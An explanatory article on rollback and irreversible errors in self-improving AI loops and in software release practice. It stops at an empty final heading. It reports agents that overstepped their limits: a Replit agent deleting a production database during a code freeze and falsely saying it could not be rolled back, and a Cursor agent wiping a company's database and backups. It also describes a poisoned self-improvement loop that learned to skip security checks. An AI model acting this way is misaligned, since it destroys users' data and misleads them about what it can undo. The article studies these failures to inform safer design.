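# Rollback and irreversible errors in self-improving AI systems

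## What makes an error in an improvement loop irreversible?

An improvement loop is a cycle in which a person or program proposes a change to a system, tests it, adopts or rejects it, and starts the next round from the result. AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through long tasks, now run such loops on AI software. Some of the changes they adopt turn out to be bad, and the harm depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo them. If undoing a change is easy, the loop can try risky ideas, since a mistake wastes a few hours of computing. Changes that can't be undone have to meet a much stricter test before they are adopted, and their small risks add up over many rounds.

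### One agent and one script

An agent might be given the task of improving how a small language model is trained. A script of a few hundred lines controls the training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The agent edits the script, trains a model with it for a few minutes, and compares the new model's score with the best so far. If the score is better, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries something else.

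Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built an improvement loop called autoresearch in March 2026. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on 630 lines of code and found 20 changes that sped up training. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the changes sped up training by 11%. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, ran a slower version for about ten weeks, in which an agent tried roughly one hundred ideas for the design of an image-recognition model. Their agent reads a log of past attempts, proposes a single change and gives its reasons, edits the code, and submits a training run. When the run ends, the agent records the score in the log, then either saves the change as the new baseline or reverts the code. Rejected ideas stay in the log, so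 the agent can avoid repeating them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state from which someone can restore it. In this example, it consists of the script as it was before the edit and the file of weights. The acceptance gate is the test or rule that determines whether to adopt a proposed change, which here is the comparison of scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to how clear that comparison is, since the model's error on held-out text either fell or did not. But an edit can score better because of a lucky run, or improve the score while damaging something the score does not measure. The loop then makes a false acceptance, which means it adopts a harmful or useless change.

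Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a change has passed the gate. People also use the word for discarding an edit that failed its test, which is much easier because no later work depends on a rejected edit. Undoing a change is harder when, for example, it passed in round 40 and someone recognises it as a mistake in round 100. The time between adoption and discovery is the detection delay. At Karpathy's average pace, a one-day delay would cover some 350 further experiments and about ten adopted changes, which the agent would have tested with the fault already in place.

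Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Kahn stops short of applying the term to Autoresearch because it tunes a different and much smaller model than the one that runs the agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a more specific requirement, that the system also revise the mechanism that governs its future updates. Self-modification is a related term for a change that a system makes to its own code, weights, memory or learning procedure. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) points out that whether a change counts depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When the agent edits the script, the edit is self-modification if the system includes the agent, script and small model, but not if the system is the agent alone.

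Koch also distinguishes changes to a rule from changes to the criterion that judges changes, which matters a lot for rollback. If the agent can edit the scoring code as well as the training script, a faulty edit to the scoring code damages the acceptance gate. The loop then judges every later edit by the damaged standard, including any proposal to undo the faulty one.

### How much of AI development already runs this way

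*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Anthropic Institute, 2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. One of Anthropic's regular tests is a small version of the running example. Claude must speed up code that trains a small model while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not carry over to real training runs.

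People still choose the goals, and Anthropic states that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. But engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its public website and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible before release. About two thirds would still have been left to find after adoption. Favaro and Clark worry more that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

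### State and effects

The script and the weights are data, so if someone saved a checkpoint, copying it back restores the earlier version exactly, and what is lost is mostly the work done since. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) builds a formal account of agents on the difference between what can be restored this way and everything else. It describes an agent's situation at time *t* as a pair (*E*, *W*), where *E* is the agent's context and accumulated information, and *W* is the set of changes its actions have made to the outside world. *E* can always be rolled back by cutting off the context at an earlier point, but *W* can be rolled back only in part, and how far depends on which actions produced it. The model leaves out spent time and computing as sunk costs. That is reasonable for deciding where to roll back to, although rolling back doesn't recover the week of computing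 a laboratory may have spent on a bad branch.

If the agent in the running example had a network connection and access to a company account, a faulty edit could make it copy private training data to a public website. Restoring yesterday's script would stop further uploads, but the data would stay on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. Nor would it return money the agent had sent, recover customer records it had deleted from another system, or undo harm to people who had relied on the model's output, because none of these are in the files that the checkpoint covers.

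An error is irreversible if its important effects remain after every available rollback and repair. The definition covers only important effects because every action leaves some trace, even if only a line in a log, and counting all effects would make every error irreversible. Which rollbacks and repairs are available depends on preparation, since a copy can be restored only if someone saved it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private script under version control, meaning software that stores every saved version of a file, normally meets all three conditions. Leaked data fails the third even when there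 are good backups, because outsiders have already received it.

For agents that keep memory between tasks, incomplete records can also make an error irreversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. It found that the ability to undo external effects was the rarest of the three. If an agent has acted for months on a false entry in its memory, deleting the entry is simple, but repairing the consequences requires a list of the actions the entry caused. That list exists only if the system recorded the connection when it acted.

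### Restoration, compensation and permanent loss

In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the previous state. *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens agents' tool calls for risk, starts from this yes-or-no definition and replaces it with a graded score. A graded score seems better suited to practice, since many mistakes can be only partly undone.

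Restoration brings back the earlier state itself. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. An agent's own estimate of what it can undo is evidently unreliable.

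Compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect that cannot be undone. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee and sending a correction after a mistaken email. The recipients have still read the mistaken email. The outcome is tolerable because somebody accepts the remaining difference and the loss has a known limit. The difference can be trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi created and then removed a table in a small SQLite database, an empty internal table sometimes remained.

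A loss is permanent when it can be neither reversed nor adequately replaced, as when an agent deletes the only copy of something. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a possible case, in which an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season and months of editing. The account is second-hand, and the Replit case is a reason to wait before declaring data gone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its graphical interface, addresses the opposite mistake of assuming that a permanent step can be undone. Its undo screen marks steps such as a completed financial settlement as locked, so that users do not expect a general rollback button to reverse them.

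The share of agents' tools in each class is hard to establish. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 change something. They labelled 115 of those 203 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These are draft labels, made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the catalogue, and most of the others were stricter. The counts therefore deserve little confidence. The disagreements are more informative, because many depended on assumptions about who might be watching and who could carry out the repair, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

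### Why the same mistake can be easy or hard to undo

Errors differ most obviously in how much it takes to undo them. Zhai and colleagues sort past actions that conflict with a new requirement by what it takes to deal with them. An action that only read information requires nothing, one with an exact inverse usually requires little, and one that needs compensation always requires something. If no compensation exists, the new requirement cannot be fully satisfied. They present this as a proposition, though it follows almost directly from their definitions. It is useful for showing where to direct effort. Only different tools, or a plan that leaves the irreversible steps until late, can reduce what these actions require; a cleverer agent cannot do so after the fact.

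An error also becomes harder to undo as more later changes depend on it. In the earlier example, an edit passed in round 40 and proved bad in round 100. Restoring the script from round 39 discards every good change since. Removing only the faulty edit keeps those changes but produces a combination that nobody has tested, and some of the later edits may have raised the score only because the fault was there. Waghmare and Sufi found a simple form of this problem in text files. When a second writer had changed another paragraph after the agent's edit, restoring the saved file erased that person's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later paragraph, but it could not resolve cases where both had changed the same line, and left those alone. In Git, a widely used version-control system, the command they used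 to step back by one saved change removed a colleague's later contribution from the history and left the agent's in place.

A fault can also persist in later versions after its original source is removed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites both its working agent and its own improvement procedure. Contaminated test tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Fixing this would have required finding and removing the instruction, or going back to a version from before it appeared.

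Whether an error is reversible can depend as much on who is able to undo it as on the technical facts. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the agent hit a problem with its login credentials and responded by deleting a storage volume. In about nine seconds, it destroyed the company's live database and the backups kept on that volume. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, could not recover the data himself, but the hosting company, Railway, kept separate disaster backups off site. It restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Recovery therefore depended on Railway choosing to act, and restoring the data could not undo the 30 hours of disruption to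 Crane's customers.

Timing also mattered in the PocketOS case. Railway normally delays deletions so that customers can change their minds, but the agent had used an old interface that lacked the delay. Railway has since fixed this, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the delay is 48 hours. Such a delay protects only against mistakes that someone notices before it ends. Checkpoints have the same limit. If the agent in the running example keeps only the last ten versions of its script, it can restore the version from before a bad edit if the fault is discovered five adopted changes later, but not if it is discovered after twenty.

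## How do self-improving systems use rollback?

A self-improving system that keeps old versions still needs a rule for when to return to one. In EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, a person largely made that decision. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, recount that the program's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Later designs automate the decision. One undoes changes that do not raise long-run reward, another requires a proof before it changes anything, a third keeps an edit only if a score improves, and a fourth keeps nearly every working version and chooses which one to resume from.

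### Undoing changes that do not raise reward

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes programs that try actions and receive numerical rewards. Each program has a policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions, and some of those actions change the policy itself. Before running an action that changes the policy, the program copies the old values onto a stack, a list from which the last item added is removed first. It also places tags on the stack, each recording a time and the total reward up to then.

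Every so often, the program runs the success-story algorithm. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₖ be the tagged times at which the surviving changes began. The changes that survive the check satisfy the success-story criterion:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

The program calculates the learner's average reward per unit of time over its whole life, then since the first surviving change, since the second, and so on. Each average must be higher than the one before. If the average since the latest change is not, the program takes the old values off the stack, restores them, and checks the previous change. It stops when all the remaining averages are in increasing order or no changes are left.

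Suppose a learner earns 10 units of reward in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. It earns 20 in the next 100 steps and makes change B, then 30 in the next 100 and makes change C. The check comes at step 400. The table gives the averages for two cases, in which the learner earns either 15 or 5 units after change C.

| Average reward per step up to step 400 | 15 units after C | 5 units after C |
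|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 0.188 | 0.163 |
| Since change A (step 100) | 0.217 | 0.183 |
| Since change B (step 200) | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Since change C (step 300) | 0.150 | 0.050 |

In the first case, the average since C is lower than the average since B, so the program undoes C. The rest of the chain holds, so A and B stay. In the second case, the program undoes C and then finds that the average since B is lower than the average since A. It undoes B as well, even though reward had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 per step after B. B's average includes the damage from C because it covers everything that happened after B. Averaging this way is deliberate, because it also credits an early change with later improvements that it made possible. Once B's entries have left the stack, the learner can get B back only by discovering it again.

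Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to find increasingly distant goals in a maze. After it found the shortest program for reaching the fifth goal, its probabilities favored that program so strongly that the sixth goal became harder to find. When too little new reward followed, the algorithm undid the harmful changes. Over a full simulation that carried learning from one set of goals to the next, the agent needed about 873,000 steps with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 when nothing was undone. In a separate experiment on learning mathematical functions, about 200 of some 500,000 self-modifications remained.

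Each decision to keep a change rests on weak evidence. The learner runs only once and cannot repeat a period without the change, so a rise in reward might have another cause. The timing of the check also matters, because a useful change may take a while to pay off. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, therefore lets the policy influence when checks happen, which means the policy being checked partly controls how long a bad change goes undetected.

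The stack can restore only the policy. If the learner has moved an object or used up a resource, restoring the old probabilities does not reverse that. Lost time cannot be recovered either, but the criterion counts it. Time spent on learning and on failed changes lowers the average reward, even when the learner can undo the result.

### Proof before adoption

A system that could establish in advance that a change was good would need rollback much less. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical design for such a system. Its initial software contains a problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the goal, which is typically to maximize the expected total of future rewards. It then searches for a program that would rewrite the software and a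 proof that running this program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its software alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. The proof must therefore show that rewriting now is better than waiting, which rules out a small improvement that would block a larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method.

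This design has no automatic undo and does not require the machine to save its old code. The machine could go back only if it still had a copy and could prove that restoring it was worthwhile. If the axioms are wrong, this protection is weak, because the machine would use the same axioms to prove that it should go back. Even if the axioms are correct, the proof behind a change typically concerns expected reward, and a change that is good on average can still turn out badly.

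The more immediate drawback is that the machine has to pass over improvements it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some useful rewrites would remain out of reach even with unlimited computing. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs it could not find in time, which for today's AI agents would be nearly all of them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another, and only a trial can show whether it helps. Statistical Gödel Machines, a later variant, replace the proof with a statistical test.

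### Keep or revert

In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent saves each accepted edit on a separate Git branch, without needing a proof or a long record of rewards. Garry's List's *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab* notes that every training run lasts exactly five minutes. An edit that slows training must therefore improve the model enough to make up for the lost steps. Because the runs are short, the agent can undo a failed edit within minutes.

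*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) traces a large family of later tools to this pattern. The share of edits that survive varies widely. According to Simon Willison, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, applied a variant to existing software and saved 93 changes from around 120 experiments, a far higher share than in Karpathy's run. Lütke's code may have had more small inefficiencies left to remove. More recently, *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) used the pattern to improve a program that finds stable shapes of molecules. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each worked on a single file in separate runs, with 66 hours of active research.

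Git keeps every accepted version, so a loop of this kind could return to one from weeks ago, but the rule includes no such step. The loop judges each edit once, against the current best version, whereas the success-story algorithm can still undo an old change at a later check. An edit accepted by mistake therefore stays in the script until someone notices it by other means.

The rule also restricts where the search can go. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that it amounts to greedy hill-climbing. The search tries one neighbouring design, moves there if it scores higher, and otherwise stays put. Their agent never returned to an earlier branch, even during long stretches without progress. Near the end of the project, it adopted a less resource-intensive form of one component and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. In its notes, the agent kept recommending a switch to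 something fundamentally different, but its next proposal was usually another variation.

### Why cheap undo favours bold proposals

That caution is odd, because riskier edits can be the better choice when a loop can discard its failures. Suppose a cautious edit has a 60% chance of gaining 1 point and otherwise loses 1 point, while a bold edit has a 10% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 5. If every edit is permanent, the cautious edit gains 0.2 points on average and the bold one loses 3.5. If the loop can discard every loss, the bold edit is better, with an average gain of 1 point compared with 0.6 for the cautious one.

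A self-improving system that can undo harmful edits keeps the gains without the losses, so edits with more variable effects become more valuable on average. If an edit's effect is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and undoing it takes no resources, its expected value is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. This assumes that testing detects every harmful edit and that the damage is confined to files the checkpoint covers. The advantage of more variable edits also depends on their taking about as much time and compute to try as other edits.

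The maze experiments of Schmidhuber and colleagues offer some support for this. The researchers varied the learning rate, which affected the size of each policy change, to find the best value with and without the success-story algorithm. When learning carried over between sets of goals, the best rate was 0.05 without undo and 0.2 with it, so the learner did best with changes four times as large when it could undo them. With undo, it solved all the tasks at every rate they tried, but without undo, only small rates worked.

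Safdar and Saadeldin's agent didn't use the freedom to take risks that rollback gave it. After a conspicuous failure, it went back to small, safe proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt, and stayed cautious until a person intervened. The study covered one agent on one problem, so other models may behave differently. Still, easy rollback seems to make bold attempts worthwhile without making a language model more likely to try them. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring the agent to try a new mechanism at fixed intervals, however likely it thinks the attempt is to succeed.

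*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) tested a more elaborate remedy. It added an outer loop that wrote new search procedures for the inner one, such as a list of recently tried directions to avoid, but kept the same rule for accepting edits. The error fell by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.009 for the ordinary loop. This fivefold improvement is a rough figure because the gain varied between runs, with a spread of 0.030 around the average.

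### Escaping dead ends

Bolder proposals help less when an improvement requires a step that lowers the score on its own. Suppose a script scores 50, edit A lowers the score to 45, and adding edit B raises it to 60. The agent has a 1 in 50 chance of proposing each edit in any round. A keep-or-revert loop discards A every time, so it reaches 60 only if the agent proposes both in the same round, which takes about 2,500 rounds if the two are independent. A loop that saves A on a side branch and starts every tenth round from there needs about 50 rounds to find A and another 500 to find B.

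Some recent systems keep side branches of this sort. *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (2026) describes a search for better optimisation algorithms that stores its experiments in a tree. Each point in the tree holds a research direction, the observations made there and any reusable files. Before an experiment, the system chooses whether to refine the current direction or switch to another, then restores the files from a suitable earlier point. *SoL-Pi* (2026) runs separate search loops instead. It started with 152 proposals for making an agent's supporting software more efficient and developed the selected ones independently, so abandoning one did not affect the others.

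The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, keeps a much fuller archive. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system draws one or more parents from the archive. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests a general improvement, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. The new agent takes a short test of 10 coding tasks, and longer tests if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

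The draw favours agents that score well and have few working descendants. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the system is over five times as likely to pick it. Even a childless agent that solves only 20% has a weight of about 0.047. Every agent with a less than perfect score therefore keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

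In this design, rollback is part of choosing which version to modify next. The system doesn't have to detect a failure first, because each draw can select an older version while the newer ones stay in the archive. In one run, the agents created at rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents. A strict keep-or-revert rule would have discarded both, but their line went on to produce an agent better than all its predecessors.

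After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in Python software, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025 and current models score far higher, so the comparison between versions of the search is more useful here. Polyglot scores in the table come from a 50-task subset.

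| Version | How it chooses the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it differs too much from a keep-or-revert loop to represent one well. It built on the latest working agent even when that agent was worse than the last, so it had almost no rollback. The greedy version is closer to a keep-or-revert loop, and it scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap on that benchmark. A greedy approach can still make large gains. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*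 (2026) reports that the Self-Improving Coding Agent, whose approach the greedy version imitates, went from 17% to 53% on its own 50-problem subset of SWE-bench in 15 rounds.

The archive omits agents that can no longer edit code. In the SWE-bench run, the system discarded about half of the agents it generated for this reason, along with any good ideas they contained. The archive also keeps agents with faults that the benchmark does not measure, and the system may select any of them as a parent again. Removing such a fault would require tracing every descendant that inherited it, which is feasible because the archive records each agent's ancestry.

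All of these versions change the code around a model, not the model itself. Ren and colleagues call such changes "more easily reversible" than updates to the model's weights. An agent's code is also small, so storing dozens of versions costs little. Zhang and colleagues hope that later systems will rewrite the scripts that train their models, but an archive of large trained models would be much more expensive to build.

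### The successors of 2026

A low-scoring agent may be worth modifying again if its descendants do well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges each potential parent by the combined performance of all its descendants. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from the descendants produced so far. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at a conference in 2026, and reports that the system scored 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench.

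*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several later results. Lai and colleagues also pool the results of an agent's descendants, but express them as a probability distribution. They draw a random value from each distribution and develop the agent whose value is highest, which gives lineages with uncertain results more chances than a plain average would. Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 93.3% on Polyglot, using a newer Qwen model. Because the systems use different models, the rise from 50.0% to 78.3% is weak evidence of how much the search methods improved. AIDE² returns to a strict gate, keeping a rewrite of itself only if the rewrite passes an evaluation hidden from the system, which makes the score harder to game.

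The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to suggest improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code that each agent can rewrite. Its agents improved about as much as the original on Polyglot, and got better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Versions without the archive of earlier agents made little or no progress. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents, so a bad edit could damage an agent's way of improving itself but not the test that would expose the damage.

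### What a restored version does not bring back

Restoring a script takes seconds, but finding out that it needs restoring can take hours or days of computing. A single SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Safdar and Saadeldin used about 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and their typical training run took two and a half hours. A loop with five-minute runs can try and discard many more bad edits in the same time. *Rehearse* (2026) observes that with greedy loops, trees and archives, it is mostly unclear whether an edit is good until it has been tested. It therefore uses the outcomes of earlier edits to help choose the next one before training starts, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* likewise scores code edits before running them. Better selection reduces the money spent on testing bad edits, which rollback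 cannot recover.

The search paths that the loop missed are harder to count. In the earlier example, where a bad edit passed in round 40 and was discovered in round 100, the agent spent 60 rounds comparing ideas with a faulty script. Some of the ideas it rejected might have worked with the script from round 39, but the agent can't tell which ones just by restoring that script. It also can't reproduce how those rounds would have gone without the bad edit, because a language model's proposals vary from run to run. It can retry the ideas in its log of rejected ideas, but it has to test each one in full.

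Safdar and Saadeldin found that such rejections can be wrong even when no bad edit is involved. On a small set of images, removing a training technique called mixup, which blends pairs of images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On a harder set with a larger model, adding it back raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent had kept the old decision and retested such choices only after a person told it to. They recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

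## How does engineering differ when a mistake cannot be undone?

Teams that run online services work much like the loops above. They keep the old version of their software, watch how the new one behaves, and return to the old one if something breaks. Designers of a space probe or a chip can do much less of this, so they put in most of their effort before release.

### Releasing to a few users first

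Tests miss some faults because a test environment never exactly matches the real one. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual way to limit the damage. Engineers release the new version to a small part of the service, called the canary, and leave the old version running everywhere else. If the two behave alike for a set time, engineers give the new version to more users. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the old version's, they pause the release and roll it back.

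Suppose a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives all traffic, 20% of all requests fail until someone removes it. A canary release, which sends the new version only 5% of traffic at first, lowers that to 1%. Google assumes that detection and rollback take about as long in both cases, so the canary cuts the number of failed requests to a twentieth.

A program can make the comparison without waiting for a person to look at a graph. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google system that analyses key measurements during a change. The release process can then continue, roll back or alert a human.

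Choosing what to measure is difficult. Failed requests and slow responses usually mean trouble for users, whereas a rise in processor use may not affect them. Limits that are too strict reject good releases, and after enough false alarms people start to ignore the canary. Google also warns against replacing the whole service at once and comparing its behaviour before and after. That comparison, which the success-story algorithm has to rely on, is weaker because something else may have changed in the meantime.

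A small canary can also miss rare faults. According to Google Cloud, some bad releases raise the error rate at once, while others fail only on particular requests, such as a change to a user's settings. If a service receives a million requests in four weeks, a 5% canary handles about 1,800 of them in a day. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 then has roughly a 16% chance of appearing at all. Running the canary for longer would help, but a team that releases 20 times a day can't test each version for a full day without overlapping canaries, which Google advises against because they can distort each other's measurements.

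Returning to the old version should also be quick. *Deployment Strategies*, a handbook chapter, describes running two complete copies of a service. Engineers install the new version on the idle copy and then switch traffic to it, leaving the old copy running. According to the chapter, switching back takes between a few seconds and a minute, and the team pays for twice the infrastructure while both copies run.

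### Changing stored data in two steps

Stored data makes rollback harder, because the old program may be unable to read what the new one has written. Suppose the old version stored each customer's full name in one field, and the new version splits it into first name and surname. If the team converts the whole database on the day of the release, going back to the old program breaks the service.

The usual answer is a two-step change called expand and contract. The team first adds the two new fields and keeps the old one. The program writes to all three while a background job fills in the new fields for existing customers. A later release reads from the new fields, and the team can reverse it because the old field is still up to date. Deleting the old field is the only step that is hard to reverse, so the team waits until the new version has run well for weeks.

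### Failure as a permitted expense

Google sets a reliability target below 100% for each service, and the remainder is the service's error budget. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives two reasons for this. Each further increment of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and people using a phone that works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a game service with a 99.9% target may fail 1,000 requests if it receives a million in four weeks.

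Developers may keep releasing while some of the budget remains. When failures over the past four weeks exceed it, Thurgood's policy halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes. The team must also write an analysis of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget. For this service, a release that fails 20% of requests would use up the full budget in about 3.4 hours if everyone received it, or 67 hours on a 5% canary. With staged release, a team can therefore make several bad releases and use no more of the budget than one bad release to everyone would.

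Employers reward developers for new features and operators for stability, and the budget also settles the standing dispute between the two groups. When little of the budget is left, the developers themselves ask for more testing, because overspending would block their next launch. Google treats the target as both a minimum and a maximum, since the developers of a service that stays far above it have probably passed up changes that the budget allowed.

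This approach works because failed requests are much alike and the harm mostly ends when the service recovers. *Embracing Risk* gives a counterexample, an app that stores people's contacts. Engineers can fix an occasional failure to load profile pictures while the app keeps running, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to shut the service down during the repair. Both faults might affect the same number of requests, but a later release cannot undo the disclosure of private contacts.

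### How often changes fail

Many software teams tolerate a failure rate that would be alarming if they could not undo their mistakes. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). About 62% of respondents said that at most 16% of changes degraded the service and needed repair, but almost two thirds put the share above 8%, and 18% put it above 32%. DORA still used these results as its industry benchmarks in April 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *Quick Check updates*).

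| Time to restore service after a failed change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 21.3% |
| An hour to a day | 35.3% |
| A day to a week | 28.0% |
| A week to a month | 9.4% |
| More than a month | 5.9% |

The figures are respondents' estimates and cover every kind of repair, including new patches, so they do not measure rollback alone. Still, more than two fifths of respondents usually need over a day for a repair, while a rollback can in principle take a minute. Recovery evidently requires more than having an old version to return to.

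DORA also concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth". Two groups of teams, together about 40% of the sample, released at an above-average pace and had few failures. Another 7% released slowly and had frequent failures. The survey suggests that releasing slowly offers little protection by itself. It can't show that releasing faster makes a team more reliable, since well-run teams may be good at both. Google's explanation is that frequent releases contain fewer changes each, which makes a bad change easier to find and remove.

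### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading, and its attempt at rollback made the problem worse. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, traces the fault back almost a decade. Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. A function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg.

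In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had switched Power Peg on. Knight released the code a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. When trading opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which now had no counter and kept sending orders. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

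Knight's staff could not find the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Flagged orders were still arriving, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

Restoring the earlier software failed because the orders had changed. The old code had been harmless only as long as nobody sent it the flag. Restoring a checkpoint that covers a program but not its inputs can create a combination of the two that has never run before. The same could happen in an improvement loop if an agent restored last month's script after someone had changed the format of the training data.

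Knight could have stopped trading before looking for the cause, since stopping requires no diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to halt the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The staged release gave little protection because nobody compared the servers with one another.

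### CrowdStrike

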